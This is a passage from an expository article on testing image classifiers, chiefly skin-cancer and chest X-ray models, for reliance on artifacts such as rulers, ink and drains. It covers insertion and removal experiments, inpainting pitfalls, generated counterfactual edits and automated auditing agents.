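Marking the skin with ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Because the ink was physically on the skin, a poor digital edit can't explain the increase. However, the marked photograph is a new exposure, so it may also differ slightly from the unmarked one in angle, zoom or light.

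A later experiment by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, gives an idea of how much such differences matter. They took 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions, changing only the zoom and rotation or just retaking the picture. The score from Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial skin classifier, changed by 0.102 on average, and the predicted class changed 7.5% of the time. The ink changed the predicted class for at least 41 of the 107 moles, or 38%, so retaking the photograph is unlikely to explain most of those changes.

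The cropped photographs are harder to interpret. If cropping had only removed the ink, the network should have cleared about 90 moles again, but it cleared 104. Cropping also removes skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have helped.

Winkler and colleagues' experiment shows that marking the skin changes the network's output, which is what a doctor needs to know. As a possible explanation, they suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma photographs used for training, but the experiment doesn't test this.

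### Six scale bars

Rulers had a far larger effect in the next experiment than in the 2020 one. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to photographs of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Moleanalyzer-Pro scored each lesion with each of six kinds of bar and once without a bar, for a total of 910 images.

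Without a bar, the network detected 20 of the 23 melanomas (87.0%) and classified 94 of the 107 moles as benign (87.9%). None of the bars significantly changed the number of melanomas detected, but four significantly reduced the number of moles classified as benign, to between 0 and 47.

Only two of the bars significantly reduced the AUC, to 0.520 in the worse case. At least two bars therefore caused many more false alarms without a significant loss of AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor who checks only the AUC can miss this failure. For example, if a bar raised every mole's score from 0.3 to 0.6 and every melanoma's from 0.8 to 0.9, the AUC would stay perfect, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the network would call every mole malignant.

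The choice of measure alone cannot explain the gap between these results and the one- or two-point ruler effect of 2020. A small average shift can reclassify lesions that were already close to the cut-off, but one of Winkler's bars moved all 94 moles that had been below the cut-off to above it. A two-point shift could do this only if nearly all of them had started within two points of the cut-off.

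One likely reason is that the networks differ. Moleanalyzer-Pro had learned from more than 150,000 images, and DenseNet121 from a different set, in which rulers were at most weakly associated with malignancy. Reliance on an artifact is specific to a trained model, so testing one model can't rule it out in another. The two also seem to react in different directions, since the scale bars pushed moles towards malignant, while most of the predictions that switched when a ruler was inserted in the later Gdańsk studies, by Mikołajczyk and her co-authors, switched to benign.

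The effect also depends on the ruler's design. Two of the six bars had no significant effect on specificity, so an auditor who tried only those two would have declared the product safe. The rulers in the 2020 test varied only slightly in size, angle and position, so a different design might have had a larger effect on the same network.

Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of photographs intended for the network, and their results justify that advice. The results are weaker evidence that the network had learned to associate scale bars with cancer. The experiment had no control, such as a plain strip of the same size, so the network may react to any high-contrast strip. The bars were also added digitally, and a bar photographed on the skin might have a different effect.

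### Designing an insertion test

The auditor should insert the artifact into images from every class that don't already have it, because pasting a frame into a photograph that already has one changes little and dilutes the average effect. Each altered image should also be compared with its own original. In *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl measured overall performance on test sets where some images had inserted artifacts. The loss became significant only when at least 40% of the images had them. A smaller share could still have changed individual predictions, but the unaltered images would have hidden this in the total.

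The inserted artifact should look like the real one and appear where the real one usually does. Copying rulers out of real photographs, as the later Gdańsk studies did, keeps their markings and colours realistic, but the auditor still has to match the lighting and sharpness of the new picture. A ruler that usually lies beside the mole shouldn't cover it. If the artifact often crosses the lesion, as hair does, the auditor can report results for those images separately, because some of the change in the classifier's output may come from hiding part of the lesion.

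Inserting only one version of an artifact isn't enough, because different versions can have different effects. In the 2022 study, the five rulers caused an average of 81 switches each, with a standard deviation of 87 and a median of 29, so one or two rulers must have caused most of them. Thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, and large frames did the reverse. Averaging over all the frames would partly cancel these effects, and the result of testing only one would depend on which frame the auditor chose.

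It also helps to vary the strength of the artifact in steps. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, did this for image defects such as blur and changes in colour and lighting. They controlled each defect with a single variable and measured accuracy over a range of values. For a ruler, the variable could be its length or contrast. If the score rises steadily as the ruler becomes more visible, the effect is less likely to be an accident of one edit. The auditor can also see how visible the ruler must be before the effect begins to matter.

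A control edit should match the artifact in size, contrast and position but lack what makes it that artifact. For a ruler, this could be a strip of the same colour without tick marks, and for a black frame, a border filled with the colour of the surrounding skin. The auditor should use more than one, since any of them might happen to resemble something medical, as the red circle may have done. The artifact's extra effect on image i is then

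e_i = |f(x_i with artifact) − f(x_i)| − |f(x_i with control) − f(x_i)|

If the averages from 2020 ignore sign, the extra effect over the red circle was between 28 and 31 points for the frame and slightly below zero for the ruler. Because each photograph receives both edits, the auditor can resample the photographs and recalculate the average e_i to see how much it varies by chance. The absolute values discard direction, so a ruler that raises scores by five points looks the same as a control that lowers them by five. The auditor therefore has to report the signed changes for both edits alongside e_i.

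Besides the average change, an audit should report at least the spread of the changes and the number of predictions that cross the cut-off in each direction, separately for each true label. A count of these crossings alone has the same weakness as the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues. Auditors should also inspect photographs with unusually large changes by eye. Doing so might have shown whether the 20-point ruler effects of 2020 came from rulers lying across the lesion or from the network using the ruler.

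If the auditor has the training data, the last step is to train comparison networks. Some should see the artifact equally often in every class, to show how much inserting it changes the output of a network that had no reason to learn it. Others should see it in only one class, as in an experiment by Katsch and colleagues, who found that this kind of training reduced performance. If inserting a ruler barely changes the output of even a network trained to rely on pasted rulers, the test is too weak to rule out that the suspect model relies on them. Each version needs several training runs, because the vision transformer's results were so erratic. Companies that sell diagnostic software rarely share their training images, so an outside auditor of such a product may have to rely on control edits and repeat photographs instead.

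## Removing the suspected artifact

Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted frames and rulers because they considered clean removal too difficult. But removal has one advantage, which is that the auditor starts from photographs where the artifact occurs naturally and so doesn't have to decide what a typical ruler looks like or where a photographer would have placed it.

The difficulty is that the camera never recorded what lay under the ruler. An auditor who removes it has to decide what to put there instead, and the classifier may respond to the replacement. There are three common ways to do it:

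- Masking covers the artifact with a uniform colour, usually black or grey.
- Cropping cuts off the part of the picture that contains it. This invents nothing, but it only works near the edge, and it changes more than the artifact, as in the ink study.
- Inpainting fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the surroundings, often drawn by a second neural network.

Inpainting looks the most natural, but a natural-looking fill can be wrong. *LightRefine-PCXR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that tubes and lines in children's chest X-rays often hide important anatomy, and that the fill has to preserve subtle signs. If the fill shows healthy lung where there was a faint shadow, the pneumonia score may drop even though the classifier never used the tube. A generative model might also redraw the artifact, such as a tube whose two ends still stick out of the gap. *Towards Improved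 Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) warns of a similar problem, in which the model may fill the gap left by a dog's snout with another snout because that is the most likely completion.

Masks can leak information too. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that the outline of a masked object can reveal what the object was. A black strip with the length and position of a ruler still looks a lot like a ruler. A larger rectangle hides the outline, but it also hides more of the skin.

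### What blank regions do to a network

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much the blank region itself affects predictions. They divided 10,000 everyday photographs from the ImageNet benchmark into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the removed squares black, because this kind of network slides small filters across the image and needs a complete rectangle of pixels. For ViT-S, a vision transformer that converts each square into a list of numbers called a token, they could drop a square's token without replacing it.

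Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions had little to do with what was left. When half the squares were black, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a partly hidden flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while the transformer classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the loss of useful content can't be the main reason for the change. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

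These results probably exaggerate the problem for an artifact audit, because scattered black squares look more like a crossword than a single box over a ruler does. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares. But they also removed people from 21,634 photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with every object marked, which left blank areas much more like the ones an auditor would create. The ResNet's predictions about the other objects changed more than the transformer's. That could be missingness bias, or the ResNet may have relied more on people to recognise the objects around them.

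Training the ResNet on images with missing squares made it much less sensitive to them, but the retrained network is no longer the one under audit. Balasubramanian and Feizi instead keep the original weights and apply the mask at every layer. They fill a narrow band just inside the mask's edge with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters aren't applied across a sharp border. They discard values that depend only on the hidden area. A ResNet-50 masked this way still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly with up to half the squares removed. The method requires access to the network's internal layers, which an outside auditor may not have.

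Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct only the outputs. They found that black patches pushed a vision transformer's predictions for brain scans towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible, so transformers aren't immune if the auditor paints over patches instead of dropping tokens. If z is the list of raw class scores for a masked image, their method, MCal, replaces it with

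Wz + b

It fits W and b so that the corrected scores for masked images match the network's predictions for the same images unmasked as closely as possible. This reduced the bias on several kinds of medical data and was often as effective as retraining.

If an auditor fits W and b using the ruler photographs with the rulers hidden, their values will be chosen to cancel the change the auditor wants to measure. Masks placed at random would be safer.

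A control edit is a simpler safeguard, as it is for insertion. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses 452 X-rays in which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. It blacks out either the box or a rectangle of equal size elsewhere in the image. It then takes the share of correct "yes" answers that change when the box is hidden and subtracts the share of correct answers that change when the other rectangle is hidden. The box contained disease in this study, but the same subtraction works for an artifact.

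### Tennis rackets without people

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used removal to search for artifacts as well as to test them. Their method, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), needs a dataset in which someone has already outlined the objects. They applied it to a ResNet18 trained to recognise the objects in COCO. For tennis rackets and people, it works as follows:

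1. Sort the photographs into four groups: those with both a racket and a person, only a racket, only a person, or neither.
2. In each photograph with both, cover the people with grey boxes but leave the racket visible.
3. Count how often the network's answer about the racket changes.
4. Do the same for every other pair of objects that appear together in at least 25 training images, which gave about 2,700 pairs, and rank the pairs by how often the answer changed.
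5. Have a person go through the top of the list and decide which patterns are spurious.

Removing the people changed the prediction for the racket 63% of the time. In one photograph, a saliency map made it look as if the network was ignoring the player. But the network missed the racket when the player was removed, and it still predicted a racket when only the racket was removed.

The number from step 3 measures how much the network depends on the second object, and the user has to judge whether that dependence is a fault. The racket is an easy case. It is still in the picture, so the network should still detect it. Forks and dining tables, another pair on SPIRE's list, are more debatable, because someone might reasonably want a network to use the table as a clue that a blurry object is a fork.

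29 pairs had a rate of at least 40%. The average across pairs was 10.0% and the median 7.7%, so Plumb and colleagues argue that grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain the high rates. The comparison helps, but it doesn't account for the size of the box. A tennis player can fill much of the frame, while many other objects need only a small box. A grey box as large as the player, placed elsewhere in the same photograph, would have been a better control.

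The researchers also checked the result on unedited photographs. The network found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without, a gap of 45.4 percentage points. Grey boxes can't have caused this gap, because these photographs had none. But the two groups contain different photographs, and a racket lying on a bench may look quite unlike one in play. Photographs of rackets without people are also hard to find, because 99% of COCO's racket photographs include people. The researchers added pictures from Google Images to any group that was too small, until it had at least 30.

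The removal test and the accuracy gap have different weaknesses, so together they are good evidence that the network relied on people, but they imply different amounts of reliance. If both figures describe the same photographs and every changed prediction was a racket the network no longer found, then it found only about 24% of the rackets after removal (86.6 − 63), well below the 41.2% it found in real photographs without people. Either the grey boxes themselves lowered accuracy, or rackets in play are harder to recognise without context than rackets photographed alone.

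SPIRE also found patterns that counting co-occurrences would have missed. The 29 patterns included people with toothbrushes and sheep with birds, although people were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest of the collection, and sheep were no more common in photographs with birds. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues controlled how often two objects appeared together in the training sets. For 5 of 13 pairs, the network lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even when the two objects almost always appeared together in training.

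### Repair by adding and removing

Plumb and colleagues repair the network by adding edited photographs to the training data until the presence of a person no longer predicts a racket. They edit both people and rackets. If they only removed people from racket photographs, every grey box left by a removal would appear beside a racket, and the network could learn that grey boxes mean rackets.

Suppose there are 200 photographs. Of these, 90 show a person and a racket, 10 show only a racket, 10 show only a person and 90 show neither. From the first group, the researchers make 40 copies with a grey box covering the person and 40 with a grey box covering the racket. From the last group, they make 40 copies with a racket pasted in and 40 with a person pasted in. Each of the four groups now has 90 photographs, and a grey box or a pasted object is equally likely in photographs with and without a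 racket.

On the full COCO collection, where most objects are rare, they only removed objects for pairs that tend to appear together and only inserted objects for pairs that tend not to, such as ties and cats. Across the 29 pairs, retraining the last layer reduced the accuracy gap between photographs with and without the second object by an average of 14% when the main object was present and 28% when it was absent.

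### When removal and insertion disagree

An artifact can pass one test and fail the other even when the editing is done correctly. Suppose whether a classifier labels an image "malignant" depends on how malignant the lesion looks and whether there is a ruler. The table shows which edits change the label under four possible rules.

| The verdict is "malignant" if there is | Remove ruler, malignant lesion | Remove ruler, benign lesion | Insert ruler, malignant lesion | Insert ruler, benign lesion |
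|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malignant-looking lesion or a ruler | No change | Changes | No change | Changes |
| A malignant-looking lesion and a ruler | Changes | No change | Changes | No change |
| A ruler, whatever the lesion | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| A malignant-looking lesion, whatever the ruler | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Under the first rule, an auditor who only removes rulers from images of correctly detected cancers will find nothing, because the lesion alone is enough for the classifier to predict cancer. Inserting a ruler beside a harmless mole reveals that the classifier relies on rulers. Under the second rule, inserting rulers beside harmless moles reveals nothing, but removing them from images of cancers reveals the reliance. The class of the lesion matters as much as the kind of edit, so an auditor who can make only one kind of edit should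 make it in both classes.

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* tested a classifier trained on skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. When the researchers removed the patches by inpainting, the classifier still labelled many of the lesions benign, although its specificity fell. They considered the reverse test, which placed patches beside malignant lesions, more serious and said its results showed how dangerous the bias could be. The removal test was also harder to interpret because lesions photographed with patches remained easier to classify than other benign lesions even after inpainting, so the patches may have been more common beside clearly harmless moles.

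The racket network is closer to the second rule. Removing people changed most of its predictions, but it was right on 99.5% of the photographs that had people and no racket, so inserting people into pictures without rackets would probably have revealed very little.

Real classifiers produce scores, and a score can change even when the verdict doesn't. A typical network adds up evidence and converts the total, called a logit, to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit starts at −4, and a malignant-looking lesion and a ruler each add 6. The score is 0.02 with neither, 0.88 with one and nearly 1 with both. Removing the ruler from a cancer photograph lowers the score by only 0.12, while inserting it beside a harmless mole raises the score by 0.86. The logit changes by 6 in both cases, so an auditor who can obtain logits should compare them as well as the scores.

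### When neither test changes the output

If neither test changes any verdict in either class, the last row of the table is the natural reading. How far an auditor can trust that reading depends first on the number of images. If removing the ruler would change the verdict for a share p of all ruler photographs, the chance of seeing no change in n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. After 100 photographs without a change, the true share could still be 3%, and after 23 melanomas, the number in the ink study, it could be 12%.

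This calculation assumes that every edit worked. If only a fraction q of them did, the limit rises to about 3/(qn), which is 6% for 100 photographs when half the edits fail. In another experiment, Plumb and colleagues used an automatic method to find the stickers in skin photographs, and it missed about 13% of them. *PRISM* (2025), which edits chest X-rays according to written instructions, reports that an older generator failed to remove medical devices at all. Any classifier would appear to pass a test that used that generator. Repeating the audit on a network deliberately made to rely on the artifact gives a rough idea of q.

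A replacement can also hide the artifact's effect by having a similar effect of its own. Black patches pushed the brain-scan classifier of Sridhar and colleagues towards "healthy". If an artifact had pushed it the same way, painting the artifact black might not have changed the score. Using several fills makes this less likely.

Finally, two artifacts can substitute for each other. If a classifier needs either a ruler or ink to call a lesion malignant, removing the ruler from a photograph that has both won't change the prediction, and neither will adding a ruler to one that already has ink. The auditor would have to remove both together, or test rulers on photographs without ink. A null result therefore applies only to the kinds of photograph tested, and even for those it puts an upper limit on reliance rather than ruling it out.

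### Text, scanning sites and chest drains in medical images

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports a test of removing the text that hospitals add to X-rays. The models had to recognise whether an X-ray was a frontal view, which the printed letters can indicate. The researchers trained one set of models on the original images and another on images without the text, then tested both sets on images without the text. Accuracy, sensitivity and F1 fell significantly for the models trained on the originals. The models trained without text did well whether the researchers had inpainted the text or covered it with boxes.

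The second set of models shows that the edited images still contained enough information to recognise the view, so the loss of anatomy under the text can't explain the drop. Missingness bias could still have contributed, because only the second set had been trained on images with fills. Covering equally large areas without text would have shown how much the fills alone affected the models trained on the originals.

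Some shortcuts aren't confined to a region that can be masked. Vigneshwaran et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*, generated versions of medical images without the traces of the site that had produced them. The disease classifier's performance fell to 0.65, and they attribute a 9% improvement on the unedited images to the site. Removing the traces of the patient's sex changed performance by only 0.004. This second result is a rough control because it suggests that editing alone did little harm, though removing the site traces may have required larger changes to the image.

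A shortcut could do the most obvious harm in the chest drain example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube between the lung and the chest wall to let the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who already have a drain. A classifier that recognises drains will do well on these patients and may miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) looks for reliance on chest drains in MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. The study attached small classifiers, called probes, to successive stages of the model and compared their confidence on X-rays with and without drains. On a large American collection, confidence in a pneumothorax was low for all groups in the early stages, and the groups diverged from the thirteenth stage onwards. Confidence reached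 0.35 to 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for patients without one. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it was higher for those with a drain. A second collection had only four X-rays with a pneumothorax, and those with drains also had a letter "R" in the corner, so its results are weak evidence about drains.

These comparisons are between different patients. Someone who has a drain but no visible pneumothorax probably had one recently, and the lung may not look normal yet. A model that ignored the drain could therefore still give such patients higher scores. To test whether the drain itself raises the score, an auditor would have to delete it from the same X-ray and score the image again.

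Removing a chest drain from an X-ray of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is unusually delicate, because the drain lies in the space where the air collects and may cross the thin line marking the edge of the lung. If the edit erases this line, the score should fall even in a perfect classifier. Image generators can also fail to separate the disease from its treatment. *RadEdit* (2023) reports that a diffusion model prompted to remove only the pneumothorax also removed the drain, and that keeping the drain required masks marking both regions.

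The auditor can check the effect of the inpainting itself on X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain, by inpainting a tube-shaped strip where a drain would normally run. If the classifier's score falls on these X-rays too, the inpainting is covering signs of the disease. Only a larger fall on X-rays with real drains would be evidence that the classifier uses the tube.

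## Generated edits and automated auditors

Cutting and pasting work for objects with clear edges, such as rulers and tubes. They do not work for fur colour, which a classifier might use to tell cats from dogs. Changing the fur from light to dark means redrawing the coat while keeping the shading, the face and the outline of the animal. Skin tone and age pose the same problem. Image generators can make such edits, either from a written instruction or by adjusting the numbers from which they generate an image.

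The new risk is that a generated edit may change features other than the one being tested. A generator learns from photographs which features tend to appear together, and its edits can reproduce these associations. If most of the short-haired people in its training photographs are men, shortening a woman's hair may also make her face look more masculine. Unlike a pasted ruler, which changes only the pixels it covers, a generated edit can change any pixel in the picture. When several features change, the auditor has to work out which one affected the classifier's score.

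### Turning an edit up in steps

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use an editor based on diffusion, a technique that starts from noise and removes it over many steps until an image appears. At each step, the editor predicts the noise once with the written instruction and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

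ē = e(without) + s × [e(with) − e(without)]

The guidance scale s controls how strongly the instruction affects the image. At 0 the instruction has no effect, and values above 1 exaggerate its effect. Penzel and Denzler raise s in small steps to produce a series of pictures in which a dog's light fur gradually turns dark.

They run the classifier on every picture in the series and calculate the expected property gradient magnitude, which is the average size of the change in output per step:

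G = (1/n) Σ |∇f(x_i)|

They estimate each gradient ∇f(x_i) from neighbouring pictures. G = 0.01 means that the classifier's output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, G is the absolute difference between the classifier's outputs for them, so it is closely related to the causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues.

A series can reveal effects that a comparison of two pictures would miss. In one of the paper's examples, an age classifier scores pictures in which a young person's brown hair turns grey and then white. The predicted age might rise as the hair turns grey and fall as it turns white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. The first and last pictures would get similar scores, but G would be well above zero.

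Penzel and Denzler separate systematic effects from noise by shuffling the order of the outputs 10,000 times and recalculating G each time. For example, if five pictures get outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average difference between neighbours is 0.1. Shuffled into the order 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, the same outputs have an average difference of 0.275. Penzel and Denzler count the effect as significant if the original G is unusual among the shuffled values at the 1% level.

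The p-value does not depend on the size of the effect, because dividing all five outputs by 1,000 would shrink the original and shuffled values of G equally. Neighbouring pictures in a smooth series are also nearly identical, so most networks should give them similar outputs. Almost any smooth edit that affects the output at all is therefore likely to give a statistically significant result.

### Fur colour and background

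Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on the full mixture of fur colours, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the network trained on dark cats and light dogs was 93.9% accurate on test images with the same colour pattern and 45.8% accurate on images with the opposite pattern, so it had learned to rely on fur colour, as intended.

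The table shows the effects of darkening the fur of one light-furred dog and, separately, the background in the original picture. All six effects were significant.

| Network | G, fur colour | Prediction flipped | G, background | Prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Trained on dark cats | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Trained on dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

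G counts movement in a network's output in either direction, so an auditor should plot the outputs as well. G alone makes the unbiased network seem to rely on fur colour almost as much as the other two. The settings in the earlier version imply a series of 92 pictures, so a G of 0.011 means a total movement of about 1.0, or one full swing between "dog" and "cat". The unbiased network's total is about 0.9, but its output stayed on the "dog" side of 0.5 throughout, so it must have moved back and forth.

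The background effects show that statistical significance is a poor measure of importance. By the same calculation, darkening the background changed the output of the network trained on dark cats by only about half a percentage point in total, yet this effect was still significant. Conditional dependence tests gave different results. By majority vote, they flagged the background only for the two biased networks, although this edit had changed the unbiased network's output most.

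The networks were easier to tell apart when the test used more images. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark-furred cats in the test set, the mean G was 0.0015 for the unbiased network, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

The background edits were also less reliable than the fur edits. One failed edit hardly changed the background but visibly altered the animal, which the editor had been instructed to leave alone. Another replaced the animal with a different subject. For further background tests, Penzel and Denzler used a simple filter that changes brightness towards the edges of the picture. The unbiased network still labelled some of the dogs in these edited pictures as cats, possibly because the filter had affected the animals too.

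They also compared how well G and six attribution methods could tell whether a fur edit would change the predicted class. For the two biased networks, G was right 82% to 84% of the time, and no attribution method exceeded 68%. The comparison gives G an advantage, because G comes from the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, and those same outputs determine whether the class changes.

### Coloured patches, grey hair and toys on a turntable

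The same measurement works without a generator. Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into ten melanoma photographs, making the patches gradually more opaque, and repeated this with five patches per photograph. They tested two versions of each of four network designs, one trained on data in which half of the harmless moles had patches and the other on data without patches.

G was between 0.0021 and 0.0053 for the networks trained with patches and at most 0.0006 for those trained without. In the ResNet18 trained with patches, the edit changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless mole. Damage to the images can't easily explain the difference, because the comparison networks were tested with the same edits. The experiment shows that networks learn to use patches when patches are this common, but not whether the 23 classifiers that Reimers and colleagues tested had learned to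 do so.

Penzel and Denzler also tracked eight network designs as they trained them to label faces as young or old. After every pass through the training data, they tested how strongly each network responded to greying the hair in one young person's photograph. The DenseNet121's response rose and fell sharply, even late in training, although the network classified the original photograph correctly every time. The results of auditing one saved version of a network may therefore not hold for a version saved slightly later, at least for individual images.

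The last experiment used photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus rotated on a turntable. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, compared the photographs with ten descriptions. The match with the correct animal was best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Rotating a real object avoids the side effects of digital editing, but turning the toy away from a side view also hides its profile, so a weaker match may reflect lost information about the animal more than a learned preference for side views.

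### Skin tone and hair length in gender classifiers

An audit of face classifiers shows how much an experiment can change the conclusion. Researchers tested three commercial gender classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from Scandinavian and African parliaments. The systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group, and the researchers suspected that the algorithms reacted to skin tone combined with gender.

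*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) points out that hair length also varied with skin tone in these portraits. Almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so a classifier that did poorly on short-haired women would produce a similar pattern of errors.

To separate the two, they used StyleGAN2, a model that produces an image of a face from a list of numbers, z. They generated 5,000 faces and paid online workers to rate each one for skin tone, hair length, perceived gender and other attributes. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model to predict the rating from z. The fitted model gives a direction to move z in order to change that attribute.

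These directions overlap. Moving z towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers therefore removed from each direction the part it shared with the others. If h is the direction for hair, g is the direction for gender, and both have length 1, the corrected direction for hair is

v = h − (h·g) g

Moving along v does not change the gender rating that the linear model predicts. In the paper's sample images, the unwanted changes in gender disappeared after this correction.

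The researchers then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, each covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Workers rated these faces too, and the audit used their ratings instead of the generator's intended values. In one set, for example, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but workers saw a man. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young, which left 5,335.

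They tested two networks they had trained. On real portraits, both networks, like the commercial systems, made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, error rates were higher for women with shorter hair, while hair length made little difference for men. Skin tone had no consistent effect among faces of the same gender and hair length.

The portraits suggest that a developer should collect more photographs of dark-skinned women, while the experiment suggests collecting more of women with short hair. The cause of an error makes no difference to a dark-skinned woman whom the system misclassifies, and the experiment doesn't reduce the gap in error rates on real portraits.

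Balakrishnan and colleagues also did not test the commercial systems, because companies can change them without notice, which would make the results hard to reproduce. Their generator was trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces, so its darker-skinned faces may lack other features that distinguish the real portraits. If so, the experiment could miss a real effect of those features.

### Letting the generator choose the change

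The edits described so far test a feature the auditor has already named. A generator can also search for changes that alter a classifier's decision, and people can then inspect the results and describe what changed.

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking harmless lesions. A generator altered skin images until a classifier's prediction changed, and dermatologists described the differences. Some were signs that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were features a classifier should not rely on, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

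An auditor can't paste in or cut out skin texture or colour balance, and one looking for rulers would probably not have thought to test them. But the generator may change several features at once, and the dermatologists may notice only some of them. If an altered image has redder skin and a slightly blurred lesion edge, the changed prediction doesn't show which of the two mattered. Each feature the dermatologists name still needs to be tested with an edit that changes only that feature.

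### An agent that proposes and tests hypotheses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, a system that automates the whole cycle. SAIA is a language model that writes and runs its own experiments on a classifier. It can retrieve the real images with the highest scores, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and use another model to describe what a group of images has in common.

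1. SAIA lists features that might affect the score for an object, such as a teddy bear.
2. It generates or edits images to test each one, then settles on a description, such as "the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings".
3. A separate language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the description is right and ten that should score low. All 20 show a teddy bear.
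4. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA looks for what the description missed and starts again. In the teddy bear example, the highest scores went to pictures in which a child was playing with the bear.

It usually stopped after two to four rounds, and the limit was ten. A full run of ten rounds cost about $3.

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted reliance on features such as colour, material, setting, or the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines two existing ones. The first detects the object and scores it, and the second checks for the planted feature. If the feature is missing, the combined model lowers the score.

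The main measure, the predictiveness score, comes from repeating step 3 with 20 new images. It is the fraction that fall on the predicted side of a threshold. If nine of the "high" images and eight of the "low" ones do, the score is 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5. SAIA's scores rose over successive rounds and were higher than those of MAIA, an earlier agent given the same tools but no self-evaluation. GPT-4 also compared each method's descriptions with the true planted feature. When reliance was strong, it preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three competing methods about 60% of the time, a fairly modest advantage.

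A description can get a high predictiveness score and still name the wrong feature. The "high" and "low" images come from different prompts, so they differ in more than the feature under test. If a generator tends to draw gulls on beaches and sparrows in woods, "prefers birds on beaches" would predict the scores of a classifier that prefers gulls whatever the background. Editing a single image partly avoids this problem, and SAIA can do that in step 2, but the final score doesn't require it.

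### No clean models

All 130 models have a planted reliance, as do ten more that Li and colleagues built to test combinations of features. The benchmark can therefore measure how often SAIA misses or misdescribes a reliance, but not how often it raises false alarms, because it includes no models without a reliance.

SAIA's instructions make false alarms more likely because they direct the language model to reveal the classifier's biases and to end by describing one. If no description passes the self-evaluation within ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that fits best. An auditor who ran it on a sound classifier would probably still receive a description of some bias. Li and colleagues could test this by running SAIA on the object detectors without the planted condition, although these may have unplanned biases of their own.

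Each of the ten additional models had two planted features. Half gave a high score only if both features were present, and the other half gave one if either was present. The table shows how many planted features each agent identified.

| Planted rule | Agent | Both found | One found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both features needed | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
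| Either feature enough | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either feature enough | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

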